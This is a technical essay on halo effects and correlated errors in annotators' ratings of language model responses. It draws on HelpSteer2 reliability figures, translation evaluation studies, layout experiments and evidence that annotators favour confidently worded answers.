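Paying a different person to judge each attribute makes sense only if a single annotator tends to make the same mistake on several attributes. Psychologists have studied this problem for over a century, mostly in ratings of employees. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, described a 1915 study in which raters judged employees of two large companies on traits such as intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. The scores were highly correlated, and about equally so for each pair of traits. Thorndike concluded that the raters probably couldn't judge the traits independently. They thought of a man as generally good or generally inferior, and this overall feeling affected every score. He called the effect a halo.

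In a 1981 review, the psychologist William Cooper distinguished two sources of correlated ratings. "True halo" is a real correlation between the qualities being rated. For example, a company's cleverer engineers may well be its more skilled ones. "Illusory halo" is the correlation that raters add. Only illusory halo is an annotation error, and it is what people usually mean by "halo".

*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) discusses two versions of halo that Nisbett and Wilson distinguished in 1977. In the strong version, a general impression changes a score even though the annotator has enough information to judge the attribute on its own. In the weak version, the impression only substitutes for missing information. For example, an annotator who can't check a date in a response may accept it because the rest reads well. The weak version is presumably common with language models,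 whose mistakes are usually fluent. Specialist annotators or reference documents should reduce it more than they reduce the strong version.

Errors can be correlated across attributes without a halo effect. A harsh annotator lowers every score. An annotator who misses a false claim will score the response too high on both correctness and helpfulness without confusing the two, because a false answer is less helpful. The layout of the rating form can also contribute. Saal and colleagues cite a 1949 report that the correlation between two traits seemed to depend on how far apart they were on the page.

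### Why a high correlation does not prove halo

Suppose one annotator scores a response on two attributes. Each score has three parts:

score = true value + shared error + separate error

The true value is the score that a careful, fully informed judge would give. The shared error is the same for both attributes, while each separate error affects only one. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, then

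covariance of the scores = covariance of the true values + variance of the shared error

Dividing this covariance by the product of the two scores' standard deviations gives their correlation, so a high correlation can come from either term on the right. The table shows two made-up datasets in which every score has a total variance of 1.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each true value | 0.80 | 0.50 |
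| Covariance of the true values | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the shared error | 0 | 0.35 |
| Variance of each separate error | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of the true values | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of the scores | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The scores have the same correlation in both datasets, but in the second more than half of it is error.

A low correlation isn't reassuring either, because separate errors pull it towards zero. If two attributes had a true correlation of 0.7 and each score had a reliability of 0.43, the scores would correlate at only 0.30 without any shared error. This may partly explain why several studies found ratings that were less correlated than the qualities themselves. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) set out to explain this "negative halo error" in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*.

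In one experiment, *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the qualities they showed were actually correlated. Only extreme differences between the sets reliably changed the correlations in the ratings. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between the true correlation and the size of the halo error. If that also holds for language model responses, a developer can't assume that halo error is harmless for attributes that seem unrelated.

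Researchers also disagreed about how to measure halo. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four measures:

- the correlations between attributes;
- the number of underlying factors needed to account for those correlations;
- how little one person's scores vary from attribute to attribute;
- whether particular raters favour particular people across all attributes.

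The first three measures would indicate halo whenever the qualities were truly correlated. The last comes closest to isolating the error because it compares several raters' scores for the same person. Saal and colleagues note, however, that some statisticians considered this reading too simple. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, argued that halo had no agreed definition. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a review by Murphy and colleagues, proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, partly because nobody had separated the true correlation from the illusory one.

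### A limit on what independent errors can produce

A developer who has several annotators' scores for each response can apply a stricter test. If there is no shared error, the covariance of the scores equals the covariance of the true values. The correlation then depends on reliability in a simple way:

correlation of the scores = correlation of the true values × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

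No correlation can exceed 1, so independent errors allow at most

√(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

For example, if ratings of two attributes have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.49 and their errors are independent, the observed correlation between them can be at most 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the observed correlation is 0.75, some of the errors must be shared.

The test can't detect common bias, a bias that all annotators have, because it would recur with new annotators and so doesn't lower reliability. If everyone gives confident answers an extra point, for example, the calculation treats that point as part of the true value. The test can detect only personal shared errors, which differ from one annotator to another, such as one person's dislike of a particular response. A correlation below the limit doesn't rule out either kind of error.

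### Applying the limit to *HelpSteer2*

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues published both agreement between annotators and correlations between attributes. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' scores) / (average squared gap if their scores were paired at random)

Squaring the gaps makes a disagreement between 0 and 4 count 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. Agreement on helpfulness was 0.791, so the average squared gap was about 21% of the average expected by chance.

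Kappa describes individual annotators, while the dataset combines three. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n scores when a single score has reliability r:

reliability of the average = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

For helpfulness this is 3 × 0.791 / (1 + 2 × 0.791) = 0.92. The table applies the formula to every attribute. The first and third columns of figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from them.

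| Attribute | Agreement (kappa) | Reliability of three-person average | Correlation with helpfulness | Limit with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 0.92 | 1 | – |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.92 | 0.943 | 0.92 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.69 | 0.498 | 0.80 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.69 | 0.181 | 0.80 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.78 | 0.060 | 0.85 |

Ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlate more strongly than they could if their errors were independent, even if the true values were perfectly correlated. Wang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it depends on three assumptions.

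The calculation treats kappa as the reliability of a single score. Quadratic weighted kappa is usually close to that reliability, but a small difference could change the result. If the two agreement figures had been about 0.85 instead of 0.79, the limit would have risen to 0.943 and there would have been no evidence.

It also relies on agreement figures that Wang and colleagues calculated after removing many of the annotations that disagreed. New annotators would probably agree less, and if so, the true limit is lower and the evidence for shared error is stronger. Before the final filter, which dropped samples with large disagreements about helpfulness, agreement was 0.706 for helpfulness and 0.715 for correctness, which would put the limit at 0.88. But filtering may also have changed the correlation, which Wang and colleagues report only for the final data.

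The last assumption is that Wang and colleagues correlated averaged scores. If they correlated individual annotations instead, the limit would be only 0.79, and 0.943 would exceed it by much more.

The final filter depended only on helpfulness scores, yet it raised agreement on correctness by 0.078, almost as much as the 0.085 for helpfulness. Agreement rose by 0.041 on coherence and by about 0.01 each on complexity and verbosity. Annotators who disagreed about a response's helpfulness evidently tended to disagree about its correctness too. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would ambiguous requests that make both attributes hard to judge.

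However, personal errors can't be the main reason for the high correlation. They make up only about 8% of the variance of each averaged score, so even if each annotator's errors were identical for both attributes, they would contribute only 0.08 of the 0.943. The remaining 0.86 must come from something annotators agree on. Dividing it by 0.92, the share of variance not due to personal errors, gives a correlation of at least 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness as annotators in general see them. That correlation could reflect the responses' actual quality, a bias annotators have in common, or both.

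The true correlation between correctness and helpfulness is probably high, because correctness, as the guidelines define it, is most of what makes an informative answer helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more for helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* than in *HelpSteer* because nearly all the newer responses are coherent, so they differ mainly in factual accuracy.

*HelpSteer2*'s correlations with helpfulness also vary widely, from 0.06 to 0.94, whereas Thorndike's raters seemed to give a good man high scores for everything. This is evidence against a single general impression raising all five scores. It doesn't rule out a halo effect among the attributes that express approval, because an annotator who likes a response has no reason to call it more verbose.

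The original *HelpSteer* had one annotator per response, so the reliability of its ratings is unknown. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between its helpfulness and correctness scores. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the scores' reliabilities would have to average at least about 0.85, which is higher than the agreement between annotators in *HelpSteer2* even after filtering. Unless the earlier annotators were unusually consistent, their errors on the two attributes were correlated too.

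### What the correlation hides

Suppose a developer wants to know how much helpfulness and correctness each contribute to overall preference, and fits a weight to each score by regression. Only the part of one score that the other doesn't predict can tell the two weights apart. A correlation r between the scores therefore multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by

1 / (1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.943, the developer needs about nine times as many labels to get the same precision as with uncorrelated scores, because 1 / (1 − 0.943²) ≈ 9.

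The effect on the trade-off is even larger. With both scores on the same scale, the variance of the difference between the two weights is about 17.5 times what it would be without the correlation, while the variance of their sum is about half. The developer can therefore estimate the combined weight of helpfulness and correctness precisely, but learns very little about how to divide it between them.

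The difference between a response's helpfulness and correctness scores could be pure noise, or annotators could agree on it almost perfectly. The published figures are consistent with both. The repeated ratings in HelpSteer2-Disagreements could help settle this. A researcher would subtract each annotator's correctness score from their helpfulness score for the same response, then check whether different annotators get similar results. Agreement would show that annotators are distinguishing the attributes, although they could still share a bias.

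A high correlation also means few discordant pairs. If the gaps between two responses follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, the share of pairs in which the gaps have opposite signs is

arccos(r) / π

with the angle in radians. At r = 0.943 this is 0.339 / 3.142, or about 11%. That would be around 1,150 of *HelpSteer2*'s 10,681 pairs. The same formula gives 33% for helpfulness and coherence, and 48% for helpfulness and verbosity. These figures assume that gaps within a prompt correlate as strongly as scores across the whole dataset, and they ignore ties.

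The discordant pairs for helpfulness and correctness are also the most vulnerable to error. Under the same approximation and with *HelpSteer2*'s score spread, the helpfulness and correctness gaps in a discordant pair add up to about three quarters of a point on average. If one of three annotators changes one score by 2 points, the average score moves by 0.67 points, which is often enough to create or remove the discordance.

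Suppose response A is terse but accurate, and response B is more useful but contains a mistake. An annotator who is impressed by B's style and irritated by A's introduces a shared error by adding a point to both of B's scores and taking a point off both of A's.

| | True helpfulness | True correctness | Scored helpfulness | Scored correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
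| Response B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

A wins on the true values if correctness has more than half the weight, and B wins if it has less. But B wins at every weight on the annotator's scores, so a developer who cares only about correctness would still train the model to prefer the answer with the mistake.

Combining the attributes doesn't reduce this kind of error. The weights add up to one, so an error that raises both rewards by a point also raises their weighted sum by a point. Every model on the Pareto front would therefore have the same bias toward B's style, whatever the weights. If the errors were independent instead, equal weights would halve their variance.

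### Whether separate annotators solve the problem

When different people score helpfulness and correctness, one person's impression can no longer affect both scores. It still affects the score that person gives, so removing the error requires more annotators for each attribute. A bias that the annotators share remains however the developer divides the work.

The next table compares these options for two attributes. The assumed error variances in a single annotator's score are 0.3 for personal shared error, 0.2 for common bias and 0.3 for separate error.

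| Who scores a response | Total error variance per attribute | Part shared by both attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One person scores both | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Two people, one for each attribute | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Three people each score both | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Six people, three for each attribute | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Thirty people each score both | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Using a separate annotator for each attribute reduces the shared part with the least annotation effort. With two people instead of one, it falls from 0.50 to 0.20, but each score is as noisy as before. Three people who each score both attributes reduce the shared part only to 0.30, but they halve the total error. The developer needs six people to get both benefits. Under the illustrative times used for the cost estimates, six people would need 24 minutes per pair, and three people would need 15.

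If several people have scored every attribute, a developer can get most of the benefit of separate annotators without collecting new labels. The developer can take the helpfulness score from one annotator and the correctness score from another, so that no one person's impression affects both. This discards some scores, which is a drawback when training a reward model but not when running a diagnostic. If the correlation drops sharply when the two scores come from different people, each original annotator's errors were shared across the two attributes. Some of the drop could also come from differences in how harshly annotators score, which a developer can reduce by first subtracting each annotator's average score.

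Researchers in other fields recommend dividing the work for the same reason. In *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, the same observers judged interviewees' personality and competence, and all six pairs of traits linked by the study's theory were correlated. The paper acknowledges that a generally favourable impression could have caused this, and recommends independent teams of raters or an external measure of performance. Independent teams would prevent one observer's impression from affecting both sets of ratings, but if the same charming manner misled every team, only the external measure would reveal the error.

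Agreement between annotators can't reveal a common bias either. The review *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly but still showed halo and leniency. The review warns that high agreement may reflect a shared bias. *HelpSteer2*'s quality checks selected for agreement, so if most annotators liked confident prose, the checks would have favoured annotators who liked it too.

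Repeated labels have the same limit, especially when they come from a single AI annotator. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score student essays several times each. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. Averaging removes only the random variation between calls, so the model's systematic errors remain as common bias.

### Cheaper remedies and their risks

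One alternative is to keep the same annotator but separate the judgements. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, told managers to rate all their employees on one ability before moving on to the next, and to disregard any general impression of the person. For language model responses, an annotator would score a whole batch for correctness and then return to it for helpfulness. This saves little over hiring a second person, because the annotator has to read most of the batch again. If they remember disliking a response, that can still influence the second score.

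Correcting the scores afterwards costs less, but it can make them less valid. The simplest correction subtracts each response's average score from its attribute scores, assuming that the average measures the annotator's general impression. But the average also measures the response's general quality, so a response with true scores of 4 and 3 and another with 1 and 0 would both end up with 0.5 and −0.5. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* notes that halo can make a score more valid when the general impression is a good guide to the specific quality, so controlling it sometimes does more harm than good. This defence of halo is weaker for multi-objective training, because a general impression may predict correctness well on most responses and still fail on discordant pairs, where it can't predict both attributes correctly.

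Another correction divides the observed correlation by the limit to estimate what the correlation would be without random error. This works only if the errors are independent. For helpfulness and correctness in *HelpSteer2*, it gives 0.943 / 0.92, or about 1.03, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. In a thesis on performance ratings, King declined to correct the supervisors' correlations this way because the errors in their ratings were correlated.

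A developer can instead collect more discordant pairs. If 25% of pairs were discordant instead of 11%, the normal approximation implies that the correlation between the gaps would be about 0.71, which would multiply the variance of the estimated weights by 2 instead of 9. The developer should choose the pairs by their attribute scores, not by which response annotators preferred overall. Choosing by preference would over-represent one outcome of the trade-off that the weights are supposed to describe, which would bias them.

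Many pairs marked as discordant will be mislabeled. Suppose 5% of pairs are truly discordant, and the first round of labels identifies 70% of them but also marks 6% of the other pairs as discordant. Then 3.5% of all pairs are marked correctly and 5.7% wrongly, so only 38% of the selected pairs are discordant. New annotators should therefore label the selected pairs again, preferably with different people for each attribute. If a reward model is used to find the pairs and was trained on scores with shared errors, it will miss the discordant pairs that those errors concealed.

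Developers can also construct discordant pairs. For example, a writer could take an accurate but terse answer and produce a fuller, more confident version with one false date. The writer knows which version is more accurate, so that label doesn't depend on anyone's impression. If annotators scoring correctness still prefer the version with the false date, the developer has measured a shared bias that their agreement with each other would not reveal. Developers can do the same for any attribute that can be checked without annotators, such as by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with a reference. Attributes such as helpfulness usually have no outside standard to check against.

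## Whether human annotators can judge attributes separately

Even when a different person judges each attribute, that person may judge something other than the assigned attribute. For example, someone asked only about correctness may instead answer an easier question, such as whether the response seems good.

The most direct test is to change something that shouldn't affect an attribute's score and see whether the score changes. Researchers have seldom done this, and more often report how well annotators agree on each attribute or how strongly the scores for different attributes correlate. Much of this evidence comes from evaluations of computer-written text done before RLHF existed.

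### Fluency and adequacy in machine translation

Translation researchers used to score each translated sentence on two five-point scales. Fluency measured how well written the sentence was, and adequacy measured how much of the original meaning it kept. They used two scales because a clumsy translation can still contain all the information.

Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared these scales with ranking. More than 100 people made over 81,000 judgements of competing translation systems. They scored some translations for fluency and adequacy, ranked others from best to worst, and also ranked translations of short highlighted phrases. The study measured agreement with a simple version of kappa:

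kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two judges gave a sentence the same fluency score 40% of the time. The study's estimate of chance agreement was 20%, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25.

| Task | Kappa between judges | Kappa when a judge repeated an item | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 seconds for both scores |
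| Adequacy score | 0.226 | 0.468 | (included above) |
| Ranking sentences | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 seconds per sentence |
| Ranking phrases | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 seconds per phrase |

Callison-Burch and colleagues thought people had trouble telling fluency from adequacy, and the high correlation between the scores made them suspect that the distinction "might be false". They recommended replacing the two scales with ranking.

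The table overstates the case against the scales. This kappa counts scores of 3 and 4 as complete disagreement, unlike the weighted version used for *HelpSteer2*. When Callison-Burch and colleagues looked only at which of two translations a judge had scored higher, kappa rose to 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy. That closes about a quarter of the gap with sentence ranking for fluency and more than half of it for adequacy. Scoring wasn't slow either, as judges took 26 seconds to give both scores, compared with 20 seconds for a single ranking judgement.

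The judges also had no instructions on how to measure meaning, or on how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next. Many made up their own rules. The correlation seems to be based on the average scores of whole translation systems. A better system usually writes more fluently and preserves more meaning, so the two averages would rise together even if every judge scored the two attributes separately.

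Translation researchers later turned to comparisons. According to *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018), by 2016 they were combining samples of two-way comparisons using TrueSkill, an algorithm that updates its estimate of each system's ability after every comparison. But they also kept scoring, and by 2017 they were using "direct assessment", in which judges score a translation on a continuous scale instead of choosing one of five levels.

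### Giving each attribute its own task

Novikova and colleagues tested whether separating the questions separates the answers. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems in the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition to turn structured data into text. Three crowdworkers judged each output on:

- informativeness, meaning whether the text gave all the useful information in the data;
- naturalness, meaning whether a native speaker could have written it;
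- overall quality, including grammar, fluency and adequacy.

In one version of the experiment, workers saw the data and the text and judged all three attributes in one task. In the other, each attribute had its own task, and workers judging naturalness didn't see the data.

The experiment also compared three kinds of scale. The first had six points. The second used magnitude estimation, in which a text that seems twice as good as a reference text gets twice its score. The third, RankME, applied magnitude estimation to several outputs side by side. Each cell below gives the correlation when workers judged all attributes together, followed by the correlation when they judged each attribute in a separate task.

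| Attributes | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 → −0.01 | 0.44 → −0.03 | 0.28 → −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 → −0.18 | 0.03 → −0.07 | 0.09 → −0.08 |

Novikova and colleagues conclude that separate tasks can minimise the correlations between attributes. This is true of naturalness, but the correlation between informativeness and quality rose on every scale. The result for naturalness also has two possible causes, because workers rated it in a separate task and without seeing the data. Someone who can't see the data can't mark a text down for leaving out a fact, so hiding the data might have been enough to produce the result.

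The paper's reliability figures give further evidence of halo. When workers rated all the attributes together on the six-point scale, reliability was only 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the limit used earlier for *HelpSteer2* would cap their correlation at about 0.04, or about 0.10 if the correlation used three-worker averages. The actual correlation was 0.54. Workers hardly agreed with each other about which texts were natural or good, but each worker tended to give the same text similar scores on both. This is stronger evidence than *HelpSteer2* provides that individual workers make errors that affect both scores, although it comes from only 300 short texts.

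Rating each attribute in a separate task made the scores much more reliable. For quality, reliability rose from 0.02 to 0.41 on the six-point scale and from 0.10 to 0.68 with RankME. Workers judging quality apparently saw the data in both versions, so hiding the data can't explain this gain.

The scores were more reliable, but the attributes still weren't distinct. Given the reliability of the RankME scores for informativeness and quality in separate tasks, the correlation between them could be at most about 0.75, and it was 0.74. If both figures describe the same kind of score, workers asked about quality were in effect judging informativeness again, even though the definition of quality mentions grammar and fluency. Perhaps the texts were all fluent enough that they differed mainly in what they left out. Either way, the quality score added almost nothing to the informativeness score.

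### How the screen layout changes the labels

In *HelpSteer* and similar datasets, annotators rate all the attributes on one form. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how much the form's layout matters by randomly assigning 917 annotators to five layouts. The annotators marked 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could be both. Each tweet got three annotations in every layout.

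Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of BERT models, which are small language models, on the labels from each layout. Each accuracy figure below is the average of the accuracy on tweets that have a label and the accuracy on tweets that don't.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
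| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Whole batch for offensive, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Annotators applied both labels least often when the questions shared a screen. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both options together may have led them to distinguish the labels too sharply. Kern and colleagues can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

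When annotators went through a batch of up to 50 tweets twice, they also applied each label less often if it came in the second pass. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue. This is a drawback of the old textbook advice to rate one ability at a time, since annotators are most tired when they rate the last attribute.

None of this shows which layout gives the right answers, because the tweets had no agreed correct labels. The accuracy figures don't show it either, because Kern and colleagues tested every model on labels pooled from all five layouts, four of which ask the two questions on separate screens. The model trained on one-screen labels may have done worse on offensive language simply because most of the test labels came from separate-screen layouts. For hate speech, it came fourth of five on the accuracy figures above, but narrowly first on a measure of how well the models rank hateful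 tweets above others.

The direction of the effect also varies between experiments. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run by some of the same researchers, in which annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive on a single screen but only 35.4% or 33.8% on two screens, depending on the order. A developer therefore can't correct for layout with a fixed adjustment. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts in the same project, so that no single one determines the labels.

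### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The main evidence that separate questions help with language model responses comes from *Safe RLHF*. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label responses from the project's first round in two ways. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when asked one overall question, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. If chance agreement is 50%, they closed 23% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement on the overall question, 38% on helpfulness and 33% on safety.

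This is the opposite of the translation result, where judges agreed more on overall rankings than on either attribute. Conflict between the objectives may explain the difference. Fluency seldom makes a translation worse, but on prompts that invite harm the two objectives often favour different responses. Suppose annotators agreed on about 68% of the pairs without a conflict and split evenly on the rest. Overall agreement would then fall to 61.65% if about a third of the pairs had a conflict, which is plausible for a dataset with so many provocative prompts.

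If annotators disagree mainly when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, asking about each separately should raise agreement much less on ordinary requests, where the two rarely conflict. A researcher could test this with the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset from Ji and colleagues, which has both separate labels for the two attributes and overall preference labels. The test would check whether annotators disagree about the overall preference mostly on pairs where one response is more helpful and the other is more harmless.

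Dai and colleagues also report that when they checked the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but less than 80% of the overall ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because 90% was also the threshold for accepting a batch of labels.

The 70 annotators were chosen from about 200 applicants and had each matched at least 90% of the researchers' own answers on a test, so they weren't typical crowdworkers. Early consultations had suggested that workers might struggle to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so Dai and colleagues wrote a guide explaining the difference. Selected and trained people can evidently answer the two questions consistently, but we don't know whether these annotators could have done so without the guide.

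Higher agreement also doesn't prove that annotators judged the attributes independently. The same person answered both questions about each pair. If most annotators marked dangerous responses down for helpfulness, they would agree with each other more. Annotators don't always agree even when the attribute is named, as the disagreements about helpfulness in MultiPref show.

### Confident wording and factual errors

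*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) directly tests whether annotators can judge attributes separately, unlike the other studies. Crowdworkers looked at two responses at a time and marked whether each contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevant material or false claims. Other workers rated overall quality.

For some examples, Hosking and colleagues secretly replaced one response with the same model's response to a different prompt. A correct recipe shown under a question about bicycle repair is irrelevant but still true, so good annotators should mark the replaced response down for relevance but not for factuality.

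The annotators marked these responses down for relevance and for misrepresenting the request. They didn't report more repetition, refusals or formatting errors. But they did report more factual errors and self-contradiction, neither of which depends on the prompt, and the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression of a response and, if that impression is bad, expect to find errors.

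Missing knowledge might explain the factuality result, since an annotator who can't check a claim has to guess. It is a worse explanation for self-contradiction, which anyone can check by reading the response. So this looks like the strong version of halo rather than the weak one. (Some annotators may instead have thought that "contradiction" included contradicting the request.)

A second experiment varied the tone of the responses by giving the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively and persuasively. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared the error rates they found with the crowdworkers', leaving out refusals.

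| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers' rate of factual errors, compared with the researchers' |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 points lower |
| No instruction | 16.2 points lower |
| Assertive | 22.3 points lower |

Crowdworkers missed many errors, and they missed more when the response sounded sure of itself. They also misjudged cautious responses, reporting more factual errors in them than in responses written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

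Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported similar rates of factual error in simple and complex responses, while the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones. If anything, the crowdworkers underrated the accuracy of complex responses.

The bias towards confident responses matters for every way of collecting labels. Annotators probably share it, so using separate or additional annotators would not remove it. It also affects overall preferences. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals did. Asking about factuality separately at least lets a developer measure the bias by comparing annotators' labels with a fact-checker's.

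Agreement figures would not have shown which attributes had this problem. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance, and found 0.64 for factuality and 0.94 for refusal. But only 3.5% of responses in the second experiment were refusals when the models had no instruction about tone. If annotators had marked 3.5% of responses as refusals at random, AC1 would still have been about 0.93, because they would nearly always have agreed that a response wasn't a refusal. Replacing the response didn't change the refusal labels, which is better evidence that people can judge refusals separately.

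### Whether annotators have a stable judgement to report

Annotators can judge an attribute only if they have a view of it, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. Such answers are called non-attitudes because no opinion lies behind them. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment, and would construct a different one another day.

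Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two public datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's scores for model responses, they found 44 cases where the same annotator rated an identical prompt and response more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a model's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot.

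The figure of 57% non-attitudes is a share only of ratings already selected for being inconsistent. The search began with 683 pairs of ratings of identical or very similar material, and 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. A score for a reply to "Hello" is also a poor test of whether people can judge honesty or harmlessness, because the reply contains almost nothing to judge.

PluriHarms is more relevant, because its 100 annotators rated a named attribute, the harmfulness of a prompt, from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, an annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8%. One annotator rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and another 0. But there were only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so the percentages could depend heavily on their wording.

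Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that unstable judgements are more permissive. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Another explanation is that someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, the filter would keep the harshest annotators rather than those with the clearest opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

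They expect annotators to have stable views where one response is clearly better, and they don't claim that all preference labels are meaningless. Views should be least stable for contested attributes and close calls, which include many discordant pairs. An annotator who has no settled view of how harmful a response is may judge its harmfulness from a general impression of the response.

Repeating questions can't show whether annotators interpret an attribute in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could answer consistently while judging a different quality. A developer has to find this out by asking annotators to explain their labels, or by checking whether groups of annotators use a scale differently.

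### Which attributes separate, and what helps

People seem best at separating attributes that are narrowly defined and visible in the text. Refusal and formatting passed Hosking and colleagues' test, which replaced the response, and *HelpSteer2*'s verbosity scores were almost uncorrelated with helpfulness. But *HelpSteer2*'s annotators agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness, so people can separate an attribute from others and still disagree about it. Style can also affect how people judge a visible attribute. Repetition passed the replacement test, but crowdworkers overlooked more of it when a response was assertive or complex.

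Annotators judged factuality badly in both of Hosking and colleagues' experiments, even though it has a clear definition and often a right answer. The difficulty is that checking facts takes effort. An annotator can see at once that a response is a refusal, but may need several minutes and a search engine to confirm a date. Reference documents and specialist annotators should therefore improve these judgments more than a better description of factuality would.

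Broad attributes such as helpfulness and quality are hard to judge separately because they include other attributes. Novikova and colleagues' workers seem to have judged informativeness when they were asked to judge quality. Helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to tell apart if the guidelines define helpfulness narrowly, as doing what the prompt asks, and if annotators see examples where the two conflict. *Safe RLHF* suggests that this works on provocative prompts with trained annotators.

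Giving each attribute its own task made scores more reliable in *RankME*, though the evidence is limited to short texts and crowdworkers. Separate tasks are also expensive for long responses. Developers who collect all the ratings in one sitting can still put each question on its own screen and vary the order between annotators, so that no attribute always comes last.

Another option is to hide information that isn't relevant to the attribute being judged. An annotator judging fluency doesn't need to see the prompt. Hiding is harder for factuality, because the confident tone is in the same sentences as the claims. A developer could have someone rewrite the claims as a plain list and ask annotators to check that. None of these studies tried this, and the rewriting could introduce errors.

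Repeating some items takes little time by comparison. Callison-Burch and colleagues showed each judge 10% of the items twice. Doing the same for 10,000 pairs and five objectives would add about 92 hours to the 917 estimated earlier for labelling in one sitting. If an annotator's answers about an attribute change between occasions, hiring a separate annotator for that attribute won't make the labels reliable.

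The repeated items show only whether a judgement is stable. To test whether annotators are judging the right attribute, a developer could again construct pairs, this time by making a response sound more confident without changing its claims. Some annotators would score both versions for correctness on a form with five attributes, and others on a form with correctness alone. If the confident version gains as much on both forms, the bias comes from how annotators judge correctness, and reducing it isn't a reason to pay for separate labels.

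## Whether AI annotators can judge attributes separately

Human annotators can't forget that they disliked a response, but an AI annotator can judge each attribute with no memory of its other judgements. If a developer sends the same response to a model in five separate calls and names a different attribute each time, no answer can depend on the other four. A joint call, in which the model gives all five scores in one answer, is cheaper, but the order of the scores then matters because each can depend on the ones before it.

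### How one score affects the next

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If the model scores helpfulness and then correctness in a joint call, it draws the second score from

P(correctness | response, helpfulness score)

whereas in a separate call it draws the score from P(correctness | response).

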